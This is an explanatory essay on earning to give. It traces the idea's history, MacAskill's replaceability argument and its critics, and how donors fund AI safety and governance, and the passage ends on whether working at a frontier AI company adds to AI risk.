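# Earning to give and the funding of AI safety and governance

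## What earning to give is and where it came from

Earning to give means choosing a high-paying job in order to donate a large part of the income. Donors who might otherwise have worked for a charity, research group or government department (direct work) pay for other people to work there instead. The idea is mostly associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Global health and poverty were the dominant causes in the movement's early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Many effective altruists now give to AI safety, work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. AI governance is the part of AI safety concerned with laws, standards, institutions and company rules.

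According to *Earning to give*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, people earn to give when they take a better-paid job than they otherwise would, believe the job is morally neutral or good, and donate a large share of their salary, typically 20–50%. The money should go to effective organisations that are funding-constrained, meaning that lack of money holds them back more than lack of suitable people.

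Earning to give differs from ordinary charity because the donor chooses a job in order to donate. A dentist who gives a tenth of their pay to a famine appeal is a generous donor, but someone who wanted to teach and became a dentist to fund the appeal is earning to give. 80,000 Hours draws this distinction but does not apply it strictly, since it also recommends earning to give to people who already have well-paid jobs and don't want to leave them. Large-scale philanthropists usually make their fortune first and find a purpose for it afterwards.

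Matt Wage is the standard early example. Kristof (2015), in *The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay*, described him as a prize-winning philosophy student at Princeton who had a place for postgraduate study at Oxford but joined a Wall Street trading firm in 2012 instead. By his own account, Wage gave away more than $100,000 in 2013, roughly half his pretax income. One of his main charities was the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. By one analyst's estimate, it saved a child's life for every $3,340, so $100,000 would save about thirty children. Later estimates are less favourable. In 2022 Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who earned to give at Google, used a figure of $5,000 per life, at which the same amount would save twenty.

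Wage was one of several people earning to give. In May 2013, *Join Wall Street. Save the world*, an article by Dylan Matthews in The Washington Post, described another, Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old programmer at a high-frequency trading firm who lived with three roommates and walked to work. Two years later, Trigg had moved to a programming job for a Chinese banking company and was still donating half his income, according to an article by the philosopher William MacAskill that Philanthropy Daily quotes.

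### From Wesley to 80,000 Hours

The slogan is much older than the movement. In *The Use of Money*, John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. He published the sermon in 1760, having preached on its text from Luke's gospel at least 27 times between 1741 and 1758. Some accounts give the date as 1872, which is when a later edition appeared. Wesley set limits on the first rule. His followers were not to ruin their health for money, work in a trade that required lying, or sell spirits to the general public. He also ruled out pawnbroking, adding that even if the good it did outweighed the harm, a Christian may not "do evil that good may come".

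Wesley followed the third rule himself. According to Kaufman's *History of Earning to Give III* (2013), he lived on £28 a year from 1731 until his death in 1791, while his income grew from £30 to £1,400, and he gave away the rest.

It is doubtful whether this amounts to earning to give. Wesley told people to leave an unhealthy trade even if they earned less afterwards, but he did not tell anyone to leave a decent trade for a better-paid one. Earning to give also relies on sending money, which Wesley did not think could replace the giver's presence. He wrote in his journal for November 1760 that it was much better "to carry relief to the poor than to send it", partly because visiting the poor softened the visitor's heart (quoted in Macquiban, 2016, *What have the sermons of John Wesley ever done for us?*). A closer precedent, which 80,000 Hours also cites, is Friedrich Engels, who worked in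 management at a textile business to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. Like people who earn to give today, Engels took the job to pay for somebody else's work.

The moral argument behind the modern version comes from Peter Singer's 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". If a man let a small child drown in a shallow pond because a rescue would spoil his clothes and make him late for work, nearly everyone would condemn him. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Distance makes no difference to the principle, so it applies equally to a faraway child whom a donation could save from malaria. The argument concerns what people owe out of the money they have, and leaves open whether they ought to earn more to give away.

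Peter Unger, another philosopher, took that step in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), in a passage that Kaufman (2012) reprints in *History of "Earning to Give"*. Unger imagines a senior professor of corporate law who could earn far more at a top firm. She would enjoy the work less, but she could donate most of the higher income and still live comfortably. Unger concluded that it is "seriously wrong" for many academic lawyers to stay in their jobs, and said much the same of many economists and scientists, and of philosophers at the start of their careers. Later advocates mostly dropped the claim of duty. 80,000 Hours advises people to do something else if they would not find earning to give motivating.

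The version of earning to give that reached effective altruism came through animal advocacy. In 2004 Jack Norris, a co-founder of the group Vegan Outreach, wrote that a person in an unrelated job who pays for the movement's leaflets does a great deal for animals. Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, developed this idea into a full argument. Tomasik (2006), in *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, argued that an activist who takes a charity job may partly displace another applicant, whereas a well-paid activist's donations can hire staff the charity could not otherwise afford. In comments from March 2014 on another essay with the same argument, Tomasik (2014), in *Making Money Making Change*, was no longer sure that jobs were so replaceable, but still thought the advice held for people choosing between a junior charity job and a very well-paid, harmless one.

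Tomasik also suggested the name "earning to give" on a mailing list, after Kaufman asked for something clearer than "professional philanthropy". 80,000 Hours had been using that term, which Kaufman found misleading.

The idea became famous through a talk MacAskill gave at Oxford in late 2011, at the height of the Occupy protests against the banks, titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker". He and a former student, Benjamin Todd, soon launched 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a typical working life. Press coverage tended to focus on the banker example and leave out the qualifications, although The Washington Post did report that MacAskill thought earning to give was wrong for many people and did not plan to do it himself, since he could achieve more by influencing others. 80,000 Hours now says that earning to give is not typically the best way to have an impact, but that many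 people should at least consider it.

### The 10% Pledge and the number of people who earn to give

Earning to give is easily confused with the 10% Pledge, which doesn't ask people to change careers. The pledge is run by Giving What We Can, a charity that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded at Oxford in 2009 with Bernadette Young, a doctor. It invites people to promise at least a tenth of their income, for the rest of their working lives, to the charities they think most effective. The promise is public but not legally binding. Since late 2023 signatories have also been able to pledge a yearly percentage of their wealth, which suits people with large assets and modest salaries. A trial version lasts for a limited time and starts at 1% of income.

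In late 2026 Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* listed 11,588 lifetime pledgers and 1,853 people on trial pledges, who had together donated $404 million. The count has grown steadily, passing 10,000 in August 2025. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reported about 1,100 new pledges for 2025 and set a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026. Pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025). That is a moderate average of a little over $5,000 each, as one would expect if most pledgers hold ordinary professional jobs and very few are traders.

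Far fewer people earn to give. In the 2024 EA Survey, the latest large survey of effective altruists, 15% named earning to give as their main career strategy, up from 10.2% in 2022. Only research was more common, at 18.5%. That 15% is at most about 310 of the 2,078 respondents. The number in the whole movement can't be estimated from the survey, because nobody knows the movement's size or make-up. The 15% may well be too low, since less engaged members choose earning to give about twice as often as highly engaged ones (21.4% against 9.8%) and are probably the least likely to fill in a long questionnaire.

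The survey's latest donation figures are from 2020, when the median respondent who said they were earning to give donated $2,000, or 4.58% of income. Only about 30% gave even a tenth of their income, the level of the ordinary pledge, and 12.8% gave nothing, while 20.7% gave $20,000 or more. Experience explains part of the gap. Among those who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014, the median gift was around $20,000 and around 20% of income. Many of the others were new and may have been early in their careers, and some may have been saving to give later.

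Most people who described themselves as earning to give in 2020 did not meet the 20–50% condition. If the proportions were the same in 2024, fewer than a hundred respondents both described themselves as earning to give and donated a tenth or more. A small number of large donors probably supplied most of the money.

### What a donation to AI safety buys

Part of the money went next to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled money from many donors and let grantmakers, who find and assess projects, decide who received it. A Matt Wage, very likely the same man, joined the fund's managers in 2018, as *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* records, and became its chair a year later, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). The managers expected to favour research on risks to human survival, above all work on making advanced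 AI robust and beneficial. They have since decided to close the fund, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with much the same scope.

Such donations mostly pay for people's time. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal on the fund's behalf, estimated that $1 million would pay for roughly ten person-years, divided between independent research and support for people moving into the field from other careers. At that rate, a gift the size of Wage's in 2013 would pay one researcher for about a year. Technical groups also need computing power to run experiments on AI models. Governance organisations employ policy analysts, lawyers, and people who brief officials and legislators.

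Donors also fund smaller and more unusual projects. The gifts in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) include $100,000 for Apart Research, which runs hackathons where newcomers try out AI safety research, $100,000 for one researcher's theoretical work, and $15,000 for Palladium, for its thinking on governance and politics. The money for Apart came from a regranting budget, which a funder gives to a chosen individual to grant at their own discretion. None of these gifts comes with a figure like $3,340 per life. A donor who moves from bed nets to AI safety gives up that kind of measurement and has to rely on their own or a grantmaker's judgment about people and plans.

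### Three kinds of donor

The money for this work comes from donors in very different positions, and only some of them earn to give in the strict sense.

The salaried earner, the kind of donor profiled in newspapers, is a trader, programmer or doctor who took or kept a job in order to donate from the pay. This donor fits the definition, gives out of regular income, and can redirect or stop the gifts at any time. The role is often temporary. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, had given about $2 million over 13 years when he left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics. According to 80,000 Hours, they still donate, though much less, and expect most of their impact to come from their work. Some people donate while also working directly on a cause. *Five years of donating* describes a donor who had earned money at the trading firm Jane Street and was already working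 in AI safety while planning to give to AI causes.

AI company employees with shares are harder to classify. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, pay their staff partly in shares, which can come to be worth more than many years of salary (Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is the obvious case). Yet many of these employees did not take the job for the money. Some wanted to build the technology, and others wanted to make it safer from the inside. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey warns people "considering joining a frontier company in order to reduce extinction risk" that believing they are indifferent to the pay is not a reliable sign that it doesn't affect their thinking.

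A fair test for earning to give is whether the person would have taken the same job at a charity's wages. A safety researcher who would have, and who later gives away most of their shares, is doing what they regard as direct work and also making a very large donation. An engineer who took the job to get shares to donate is earning to give. So is a researcher who would rather leave but stays another year to have more shares to donate. Motives are mixed and can change later, so even many of the employees themselves will remain unsure whether the label applies.

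Founders and investors with fortunes usually fall outside the definition of earning to give. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later turned to large-scale giving with his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried is the well-known exception among founders, because he started the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give. FTX later collapsed amid fraud.

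## The argument for earning money in order to donate it

People who recommend charity work as an ethical career usually say that it makes a difference. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) accepted that standard but argued that charity work often does badly by it. MacAskill's "Weak Claim" is that someone who wants to help others typically does better to donate from a well-paid, "morally innocuous" job than to work in the charity sector. A job is morally innocuous if there is no strong objection to it apart from its consequences. His examples include engineering, pharmacy, private medicine and flying planes. He also made a bolder claim about controversial jobs, which raises separate questions about harm.

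The Weak Claim concerns what a person has most altruistic reason to do and leaves open whether anyone is obliged to do it. Michael Cholbi argues in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* that a duty to choose the career that does the most good would demand too much of people, and MacAskill could agree and still hold the Weak Claim.

### MacAskill's four premises

MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who can either work for a charity as a doctor in a poor country, for an average of $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays an average of $150,000. If she takes the better-paid job, lives on $50,000 and donates the rest, she can pay for two charity workers where there would otherwise have been one.

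She can also give to the best charity she knows of, whether or not it would hire her as a doctor. Charities differ in how much good they do even more than jobs differ in salary. MacAskill cited a 2006 comparison of health programmes in poor countries, in which the best produced 60 times as much benefit as the median one from the same resources. If that is right, a donor who gives the best programme an amount equal to half a charity worker's salary does far more good than someone who works at a median one.

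Money is also easier to redirect than a career. Over thirty years Sophie will probably change her mind about which problem matters most, or learn of a better way to tackle it. A donor who decides that climate change is more urgent than poverty can switch charities next month, while an aid worker who reaches the same conclusion may have to retrain.

The last premise is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same job about as well. *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours article, illustrates the idea with a car crash. You regain consciousness to find paramedics about to treat your badly injured mother. You push them aside and give first aid yourself, which saves her life but damages her spine. She would have recovered fully if you had stood back, so although you saved her life, the only difference you made was the damage to her spine. A person's counterfactual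 impact is this difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise.

MacAskill applied this to Sophie. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor and the next candidate would save nine, taking the medical job saves one extra life a week. But if she turned down the well-paid job, whoever took it would probably donate very little, so nearly all of her giving would be extra.

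He then conservatively guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have hired the graduate, and that half the good done in the charity job would have happened anyway. Combining these figures, he calculated that donating would do 40 times as much good as taking the job (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

The estimate multiplies several guesses together, so changing any one of them can change the result a lot. If the replacement does nine-tenths as well, as Sophie's does, the result is 200. For someone with a job offer from a charity as good as any they could fund, the factor of ten no longer applies and the result is 4.

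### A worked example

The comparison comes down to two quantities:

- The donor's impact is the gift multiplied by the good done per marginal dollar, meaning the next dollar the charity receives.
- The charity worker's impact is the good that worker would do in the post minus the good the next candidate would do.

In an example with invented numbers, a graduate could earn $150,000 a year at a company, spend $50,000 on tax and $50,000 on living costs, and donate the remaining $50,000. The donation would pay the salary of one extra charity worker, who would ordinarily produce 50 units of good a year (a unit might be a year of healthy life). If the graduate took a job at the charity instead, they would produce 60 units, but the next candidate would have produced 50, so the graduate would add only 10. Earning to give would therefore do five times as much good.

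| Change to the invented example | Donor adds | Charity worker adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 − 50 = 10 | Earning |
| The gift is only $8,000 | 8 | 10 | Charity job, narrowly |
| The graduate is exceptional and would produce 120 units | 50 | 120 − 50 = 70 | Charity job |
| The charity can find nobody else suitable, so $1,000 buys only 0.2 units | 10 | 60 − 10 = 50 | Charity job |
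| The displaced candidate fills an empty post elsewhere and adds 45 units there | 50 | 10 + 45 = 55 | Charity job, narrowly |
| The donor finds a charity ten times as effective but can't get a job there | 500 | 10 | Earning |
| The job is at a charity ten times as effective, which already has all the money it can use | 50, at an ordinary charity | 600 − 500 = 100 | Charity job |

The case where the charity can find nobody else matters most. The 10 units subtracted in that case are what the charity could still do with the unspent salary. A shortage of suitable people weakens the argument for earning to give in two ways. Nobody replaces the graduate, and donations are less useful because the charity has nobody to spend them on. Pay and replaceability both depend on the charity being able to hire a good second candidate, though MacAskill treated them as separate premises.

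Two early advocates, Benjamin Todd and Sebastian Farquhar, conceded this point when they defended 80,000 Hours in a debate in The Oxford Left Review's *Issue 7* (2012). They wrote that paying for several campaigners does more good than becoming one, other things being equal, but that becoming a campaigner is better if there aren't enough equally skilled campaigners to fund.

Gifts can be replaceable too. If a large foundation would have met the charity's budget anyway, a donor's gift frees the foundation's money for its next project, and the gift does only as much good as that project.

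### How replaceable charity workers are

The early 80,000 Hours article on the car crash, now marked as out of date, concluded that most people would make a difference of "almost zero" in a conventionally ethical job, because such jobs attract so many applicants that the runner-up must be nearly as good. 80,000 Hours took back much of this claim in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the first choice may be much better than the second. The person who would otherwise have got the job can also do something useful elsewhere. Someone in a high-impact job would still make a large difference even if half the good would have happened anyway.

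80,000 Hours apologised for having presented "a misleadingly simple view", which it feared had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own. It still thought that replaceability favoured earning to give, because few people donate 30% or more of their income, so a donor's gifts would very likely not have happened otherwise. But it now called this a relatively weak argument. It put more weight on the flexibility of money, good research into where to give, the skills and contacts that well-paid jobs often provide, and the case for people who are unusually good at earning to specialise in it.

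Economics gives another reason to doubt the figure of almost zero. When one more person looks for work in a field, wages fall very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for different fields. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses this model to estimate how many jobs one entrant adds. The answer is between zero and one. It equals employers' responsiveness to wages divided by the combined responsiveness of employers and workers. If both respond equally, one entrant adds half a job.

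An extra person who enters banking or consultancy, where people move easily to other industries, is estimated to add less than half a job. In charities the figure is perhaps between a half and one, because people who badly want to do charity work tend to stay when pay falls. An extra applicant to a medical school with a fixed number of places adds almost no extra doctors. A specialised organisation that struggles to fill its posts, as the charity evaluator GiveWell did at the time, gains nearly a whole worker from an extra recruit.

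These estimates are informed guesses, since economists have measured the responses in very few individual industries. The model also treats all workers as equally skilled, so it leaves out the quality of the applicants.

How hard the top candidate is to replace depends on how ability is distributed. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) simulated random pools of applicants in a spreadsheet. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very high values, as income does, the gap widened. A larger pool puts more people close behind the best applicant, but it also raises the chance that the best applicant is exceptional, and in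 the log-normal simulation the second effect was larger. A larger pool could therefore make the top candidate harder to replace.

Whether the gap widens as more people apply depends on how widely ability varies. With a moderately narrower spread, the gap stayed the same however many people applied, and mistakes in judging applicants shrank it further. Calling a distribution "log-normal" doesn't establish how much the top people produce. In a simulation by one commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, the top 1% could produce anywhere from 1.02% to 9.5% of the total, depending on the spread. Another commenter warned against inferring talent from success, because an author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times longer than the median may be only slightly better in a market where the winner takes most of the sales.

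Data on scientists suggest a middling answer. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) reports that researchers at the 90th percentile are very roughly 1.5 to 5 times as productive as those at the 10th. Among the most productive, the distribution follows a power law with an exponent of about two to three. In such a distribution, the best person is typically 26% to 41% more productive than the second best, whatever the size of the group. An employer that hired its second choice instead of its first would therefore lose about 21% to 29% of the post's output. The loss in real hiring is probably smaller, because this estimate assumes that the employer can tell who is best.

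Employers give a somewhat higher figure. Siobhan Ball asked whether the effective altruism movement was still short of talent after applying for about 25 jobs linked to it, each with hundreds of applicants. In the replies to Ball (2025), *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, one commenter cited a survey of the movement's leaders from the year before, in which the median respondent valued the difference between their first and second choice of candidate at $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. Ball said that only seven people had answered. Another commenter put the difference at about a third of the value of the position and thought even that too high. Employers know what their first choice went on to achieve but can only guess what the runner-up would have achieved, and the same hiring round with different test questions might well select a different candidate.

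A charity worker who is the first choice therefore probably adds roughly a fifth to a third of what the post produces, or more if the employer has no acceptable second choice. In the invented example, that is about 12 to 20 units, well above "almost zero" but still far below the 50 units from the gift. If the survey's dollar figures are yearly, they are much less favourable to earning. The junior gap would equal the invented gift, and the senior gap would be more than most people could donate in a year.

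### How much of the salary is left to give

The comparison also depends on the size of the gift, which is easy to overestimate. MacAskill put charity salaries at about $32,000 to start with and $100,000 at the most senior levels. Some finance jobs started at $50,000 before bonuses and rose to hundreds of thousands or millions. He thought it conservative to assume that average lifetime earnings were several times higher in the lucrative career, but conceded that median earnings might well differ by less than a factor of three. A few very high earners pull up the average, and most people who try will never be among them. He added that salary rankings ignore how soon people leave a profession, the extra costs of working in it, and bad years for the industry. However, the rankings also leave out share options, which can raise pay a great deal.

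Many people won't get such a job. MacAskill suggested applying anyway and trying the work for a year or two, because he thought it fairly easy to move from a lucrative career into charity work later. Someone who fails to get into finance might still become a doctor or a pilot.

Sophie's budget leaves out tax. She earns $150,000, lives on $50,000 and gives away the other $100,000. If tax took a third of her salary, she could fund one charity worker instead of two, and MacAskill's factor of 40 would fall to 20. Tax relief on donations would restore part of the loss. In the comments on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a member of 80,000 Hours also left out tax, describing a management consultant who earns £100,000, keeps £30,000 and spends £70,000 on hiring a better fundraiser for Oxfam.

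Living costs vary more than taxes do, because donors partly choose them. MacAskill wrote in Quartz that Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman had a combined income of just under $245,000 in 2013 and lived on $15,280, excluding taxes and savings. Very few people live on so small a share of their income. The median gift among people who said they were earning to give in 2020 was $2,000. In the invented example, that buys two units of good, a fifth of what the charity worker adds, so the argument fails for a gift of that size. It succeeds easily for the 20% of these donors who gave $20,000 or more.

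### Brooks on the donor's character

In a 2013 New York Times column, David Brooks agreed that Jason Trigg, the programmer at a trading firm, could save many lives, but urged caution on anyone thinking of copying him. He argued that people grow more like their colleagues, so someone who goes into finance to fight malaria will gradually care more about the hedge fund and less about malaria. He also feared that devotion to distant strangers would weaken a person's affection for those nearby. His main worry was that people who take a job mostly to fund charity turn themselves into "a machine for the redistribution of wealth", whereas he saw a human life as an end in itself. He wrote that anyone whose deepest concern is dying children in Africa or Bangladesh should probably go there.

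The point about colleagues is a prediction, so the comparison can account for it by reducing the donor's expected gift to reflect the chance that they stop giving. MacAskill treated it this way, along with the risk of burning out in a job one hates. He recommended joining a community of like-minded people and announcing the plan publicly, so that dropping it would be embarrassing, or even signing a legally binding deed. Singer replied in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) with examples of people who had earned to give for years and kept their motivation. MacAskill pointed to Trigg himself, who had kept up his donations. Because both men picked their examples, the examples show that a donor can stay committed but not how many do.

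Brooks's worry about becoming a means is harder to test and less convincing. Someone who chooses to fund malaria nets is pursuing a goal of their own, and an accountant at a famine charity also does the job for the sake of what it achieves. But Brooks is right that a career takes up much of a person's life, and that a donor who finds the work empty suffers in a way the formula leaves out. MacAskill deliberately set such personal effects aside because he was asking only what altruism recommends.

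### Mills on justice, and the institutional critics

Pete Mills, writing against Todd and Farquhar in The Oxford Left Review, argued that bankers and corporate lawyers grow rich from their position in an exploitative system, and that a donor who relies on such a job needs the exploitation to continue in order to relieve its effects. The donor's gifts rise and fall with the employer's profits, so the donor starts to see a strike or a tax on the wealthy as a threat, a result Mills called "a toxic political quietism".

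Todd and Farquhar answered that some well-paid jobs, such as medicine, don't perpetuate capitalism, and that a controversial job will exist whether or not a particular graduate takes it. They added that socialists may have to do things now that a socialist society would not need, as Engels did when he became a factory manager so that Marx could write about eliminating factory managers.

Engels's example did not persuade Mills, who wrote that the compromise was temporary and that the double life drove Engels to illness, depression and breakdown. Mills also rejected the idea that political action is a job like any other, which one person can pay another to do: "no one will replace you if you fail to think, and do, politics."

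Todd and Farquhar's argument is stronger than Mills's for a single graduate choosing between two job offers, because the bank will stay open if the graduate turns it down. Mills's objection is stronger against an organisation that advises thousands of graduates. The formula compares one person's options while everyone else's behaviour stays the same, so it leaves out what those graduates might achieve by acting together. A donor can pay an organiser's salary, but a strike or a mass protest also needs people to take part.

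Mills also complained of the "dubious precision" of the numbers, with some justification. In November 2011 MacAskill told readers of the Oxford Uehiro Centre blog that each member of 80,000 Hours could expect to save over 10,000 lives. Six months later Todd and Farquhar wrote that saving about a thousand was comparatively easy, and that a moderately successful donor would save over 2,000. They argued that rough estimates are better than none, and asked what reason someone who wants to make a difference has for choosing a career if nobody can estimate the good it does. Mills thought this approach would always miss the largest political changes, such as the civil rights movement, which look impossible until they happen.

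Some philosophers have extended the criticism to effective altruism as a whole. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) argued that the movement has succeeded mainly because it is compatible with existing institutions, and much less because of the value of its moral theory. This might explain why banks and technology companies tolerate donors so easily, but it doesn't show that the donations do little good.

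MacAskill replied to such critics that his argument works for almost any cause, including anti-capitalism, because money can pay for most things. He also agreed with them that the rich keep most of the world's wealth instead of sharing it with the poor. He wrote that earning to give does so much good only because of this, and that donors should try to bring about a world in which his conclusion no longer holds.

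## Whether donations can justify a harmful job

MacAskill's Weak Claim covers only jobs that face no strong moral objection. In the same paper, he also made a "Strong Claim" that donating from a well-paid but "morally controversial" job is often better than donating from a harmless job that pays less. His examples were engineering for a petrochemical company, working in the arms industry, and speculating on wheat, which makes food prices less stable for poor people. He argued that such jobs tend to pay more because fewer people want them.

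He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, such as hit man, drug dealer, child trafficker or concentration camp guard. He thought that hardly any morally sensitive person could bring themselves to do such work, and that anyone who did would discredit earning to give. He also thought the moral objections that don't depend on consequences were much stronger for these jobs.

### The argument from replacement

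Suppose Sophie, the graduate in MacAskill's earlier example, can become a petrochemical engineer. If she turns the job down, another engineer takes it and the company emits about as much carbon dioxide as before. If she accepts, emissions stay the same or fall slightly, because she cares about the climate and the other engineer probably doesn't. Either way, her donations add to what would otherwise have been given. Nobody ends up worse off, and MacAskill argued that the world's poorest people, if they understood the situation, would all ask her to take the job.

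He compared her to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save nineteen people by killing one other person, who would have died anyway. Even Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, supposed that Jim should probably do it, though he objected that utilitarians find the question too easy.

Wheat trading is harder to defend. A trader who replaces another trader makes different trades, so some people lose who would otherwise have been fine. Here MacAskill relied on the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. If the altruistic trader avoids the most damaging trades, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does at least as much damage as whoever would otherwise have the job, her donations have to do far more good than the damage. MacAskill agreed, for example, that it seems wrong to bomb a factory and kill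 100 civilians in order to save 101 others.

Peter Singer applied the reasoning to a case that MacAskill had ruled out. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), he considered a soldier who can guard a death camp or go to the front. If the soldier chooses the front, he will probably die, and the guard who takes his place may be a sadist. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would first ask whether refusing would change anything. Singer added that an insider can press an organisation to change, or leave and expose what it does.

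MacAskill's extreme example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Any objection to harmful jobs, he wrote, has to explain why Schindler acted well. But Schindler was already in an emergency and could rescue people whom almost nobody else could reach. A graduate choosing between an oil company and an engineering firm can avoid the harm much more easily.

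### Objections to the argument

In 2015, 80,000 Hours rejected the inference that a job's direct harm doesn't matter because someone else would do the job anyway. Replaceability shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks. An extra worker in a harmful industry usually causes some extra harm, just as an extra charity worker usually adds part of a job to the charity sector.

MacAskill also assumes both that the job pays a premium because it is unpopular and that someone else would take it. These premises are in tension. Both can be true, since many people will do unpleasant work for enough money. However, a larger premium is more reason to suspect that the employer would struggle to fill the post. Similarly, someone who earns a lot because they are unusually good at a harmful job probably does more harm than their replacement would.

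Williams had a different kind of objection. In another of his examples, a chemist named George is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with far greater zeal. George is deeply opposed to chemical weapons, and Williams thought this gave him a strong reason to refuse, even though more weapons would result. Williams held that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that the likely conduct of others does not remove it.

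MacAskill granted the point about George but thought few graduates were in his position. Many have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and young people often haven't formed such commitments. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner who hates oil companies because they raise emissions should drop the objection to working for one if taking the job would lower emissions overall.

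The first reply has the awkward implication that a student who has never thought about the climate would have less reason to refuse the job than one who has. The second works for a campaigner who cares only about the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but not for one who thinks taking part is wrong.

Kenan Malik objected in The Guardian in October 2023 that Singer's logic could excuse almost anything, including Sam Bankman-Fried's conduct. A fraudster could always say that another fraudster would have given less to charity. This is a little unfair to MacAskill's version of the argument, which doesn't excuse Bankman-Fried. Nobody else was waiting to defraud FTX's customers in his place, so his fraud caused harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But Malik is right about how people would use the argument. The person who wants the job also estimates what would happen if they didn't take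 it, and usually nobody can check the estimate.

The harm itself is often just as hard to estimate. An Oxford Uehiro Centre post quotes a writer named Allen, who claimed more than three decades on Wall Street, as saying that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate "more than they have ever made" to undo the damage.

### The advice of 80,000 Hours

MacAskill's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, has mostly argued against the Strong Claim. In 2017 it advised people to avoid careers that do significant direct harm, even when donations seem to outweigh the harm, partly because such harm can be hidden or hard to measure. The current version of its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, still holds that in "the vast majority of cases" it is a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the overall benefits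 seem greater. It treats Schindler's case as an exception for emergencies.

Part of the case against taking a harmful job to fund donations rests on rights, which most moral philosophers think people may not violate for a modest gain. Much of the rest would matter even to someone who cares only about results. A harmful job can damage the donor's character and motivation, as well as the reputation of any movement the donor belongs to. It can also make the work look respectable to people who will donate nothing. The option with the highest estimated benefit is probably one whose benefit has been overestimated. And there is often a similar but harmless job that pays almost as well, such as venture capital for someone drawn to a deceptive part of finance.

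80,000 Hours thinks a harmful job can sometimes be justified. Its rough test is whether the benefits are, with high confidence, 100 times as large as the harms. People who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, and people who put more weight on moral rules might require over 1,000. Below that level, the donor should ask whether the job uses people as a means, exploits them, treats them unjustly, or makes them worse off without their consent. If it does, they should probably decline. If the harm is a side effect and raises none of these problems, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough.

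The article's example is a finance worker who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation. 80,000 Hours assumes that a dollar given there does as much good as $80 given to random Americans, so the yearly donation is equivalent to giving them $4 million. One rough estimate of the harm a finance worker does to the American economy is about $70,000 a year, and another, of the damage from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely, is $42,000. The good from the donations is therefore over 50 times the larger harm, or about 36 times the total if the harms are separate and the job causes both.

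Neither ratio reaches 100, so whether donations can justify a job depends on its details. 80,000 Hours sees little wrong with a hedge fund that wins money from wealthy investors who understand the risks, but it condemns selling people mortgages they can't afford while hiding the danger. It also accepts that the average is a poor guide to the worst jobs, and that some bank executives before the 2008 crisis probably did more harm than their whole income could have repaired. That concession fits Allen's complaint better than it fits the Strong Claim.

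80,000 Hours guesses that donations would also usually fail to justify working in factory farming, weapons development, lobbying for industries that depend on political favours, or marketing for tobacco or gambling, though it says any of these guesses could be wrong. It rules out ever committing fraud in order to donate, a point that the charges against Bankman-Fried made prominent.

### Earning at a frontier AI company

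For donors to AI safety, the most pressing case is a job at a frontier AI company. Many of these donors believe advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or escape human control. If they are right, a donor who works as an engineer making the models more capable may be adding to the danger their donations are meant to reduce.

According to a bibliography's summary of Koehler's 2023 review of jobs at AI companies for 80,000 Hours, most of these jobs probably speed up AI progress, including those outside research and engineering. A salesperson, for instance, brings in revenue that pays for computing power. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to write rules.

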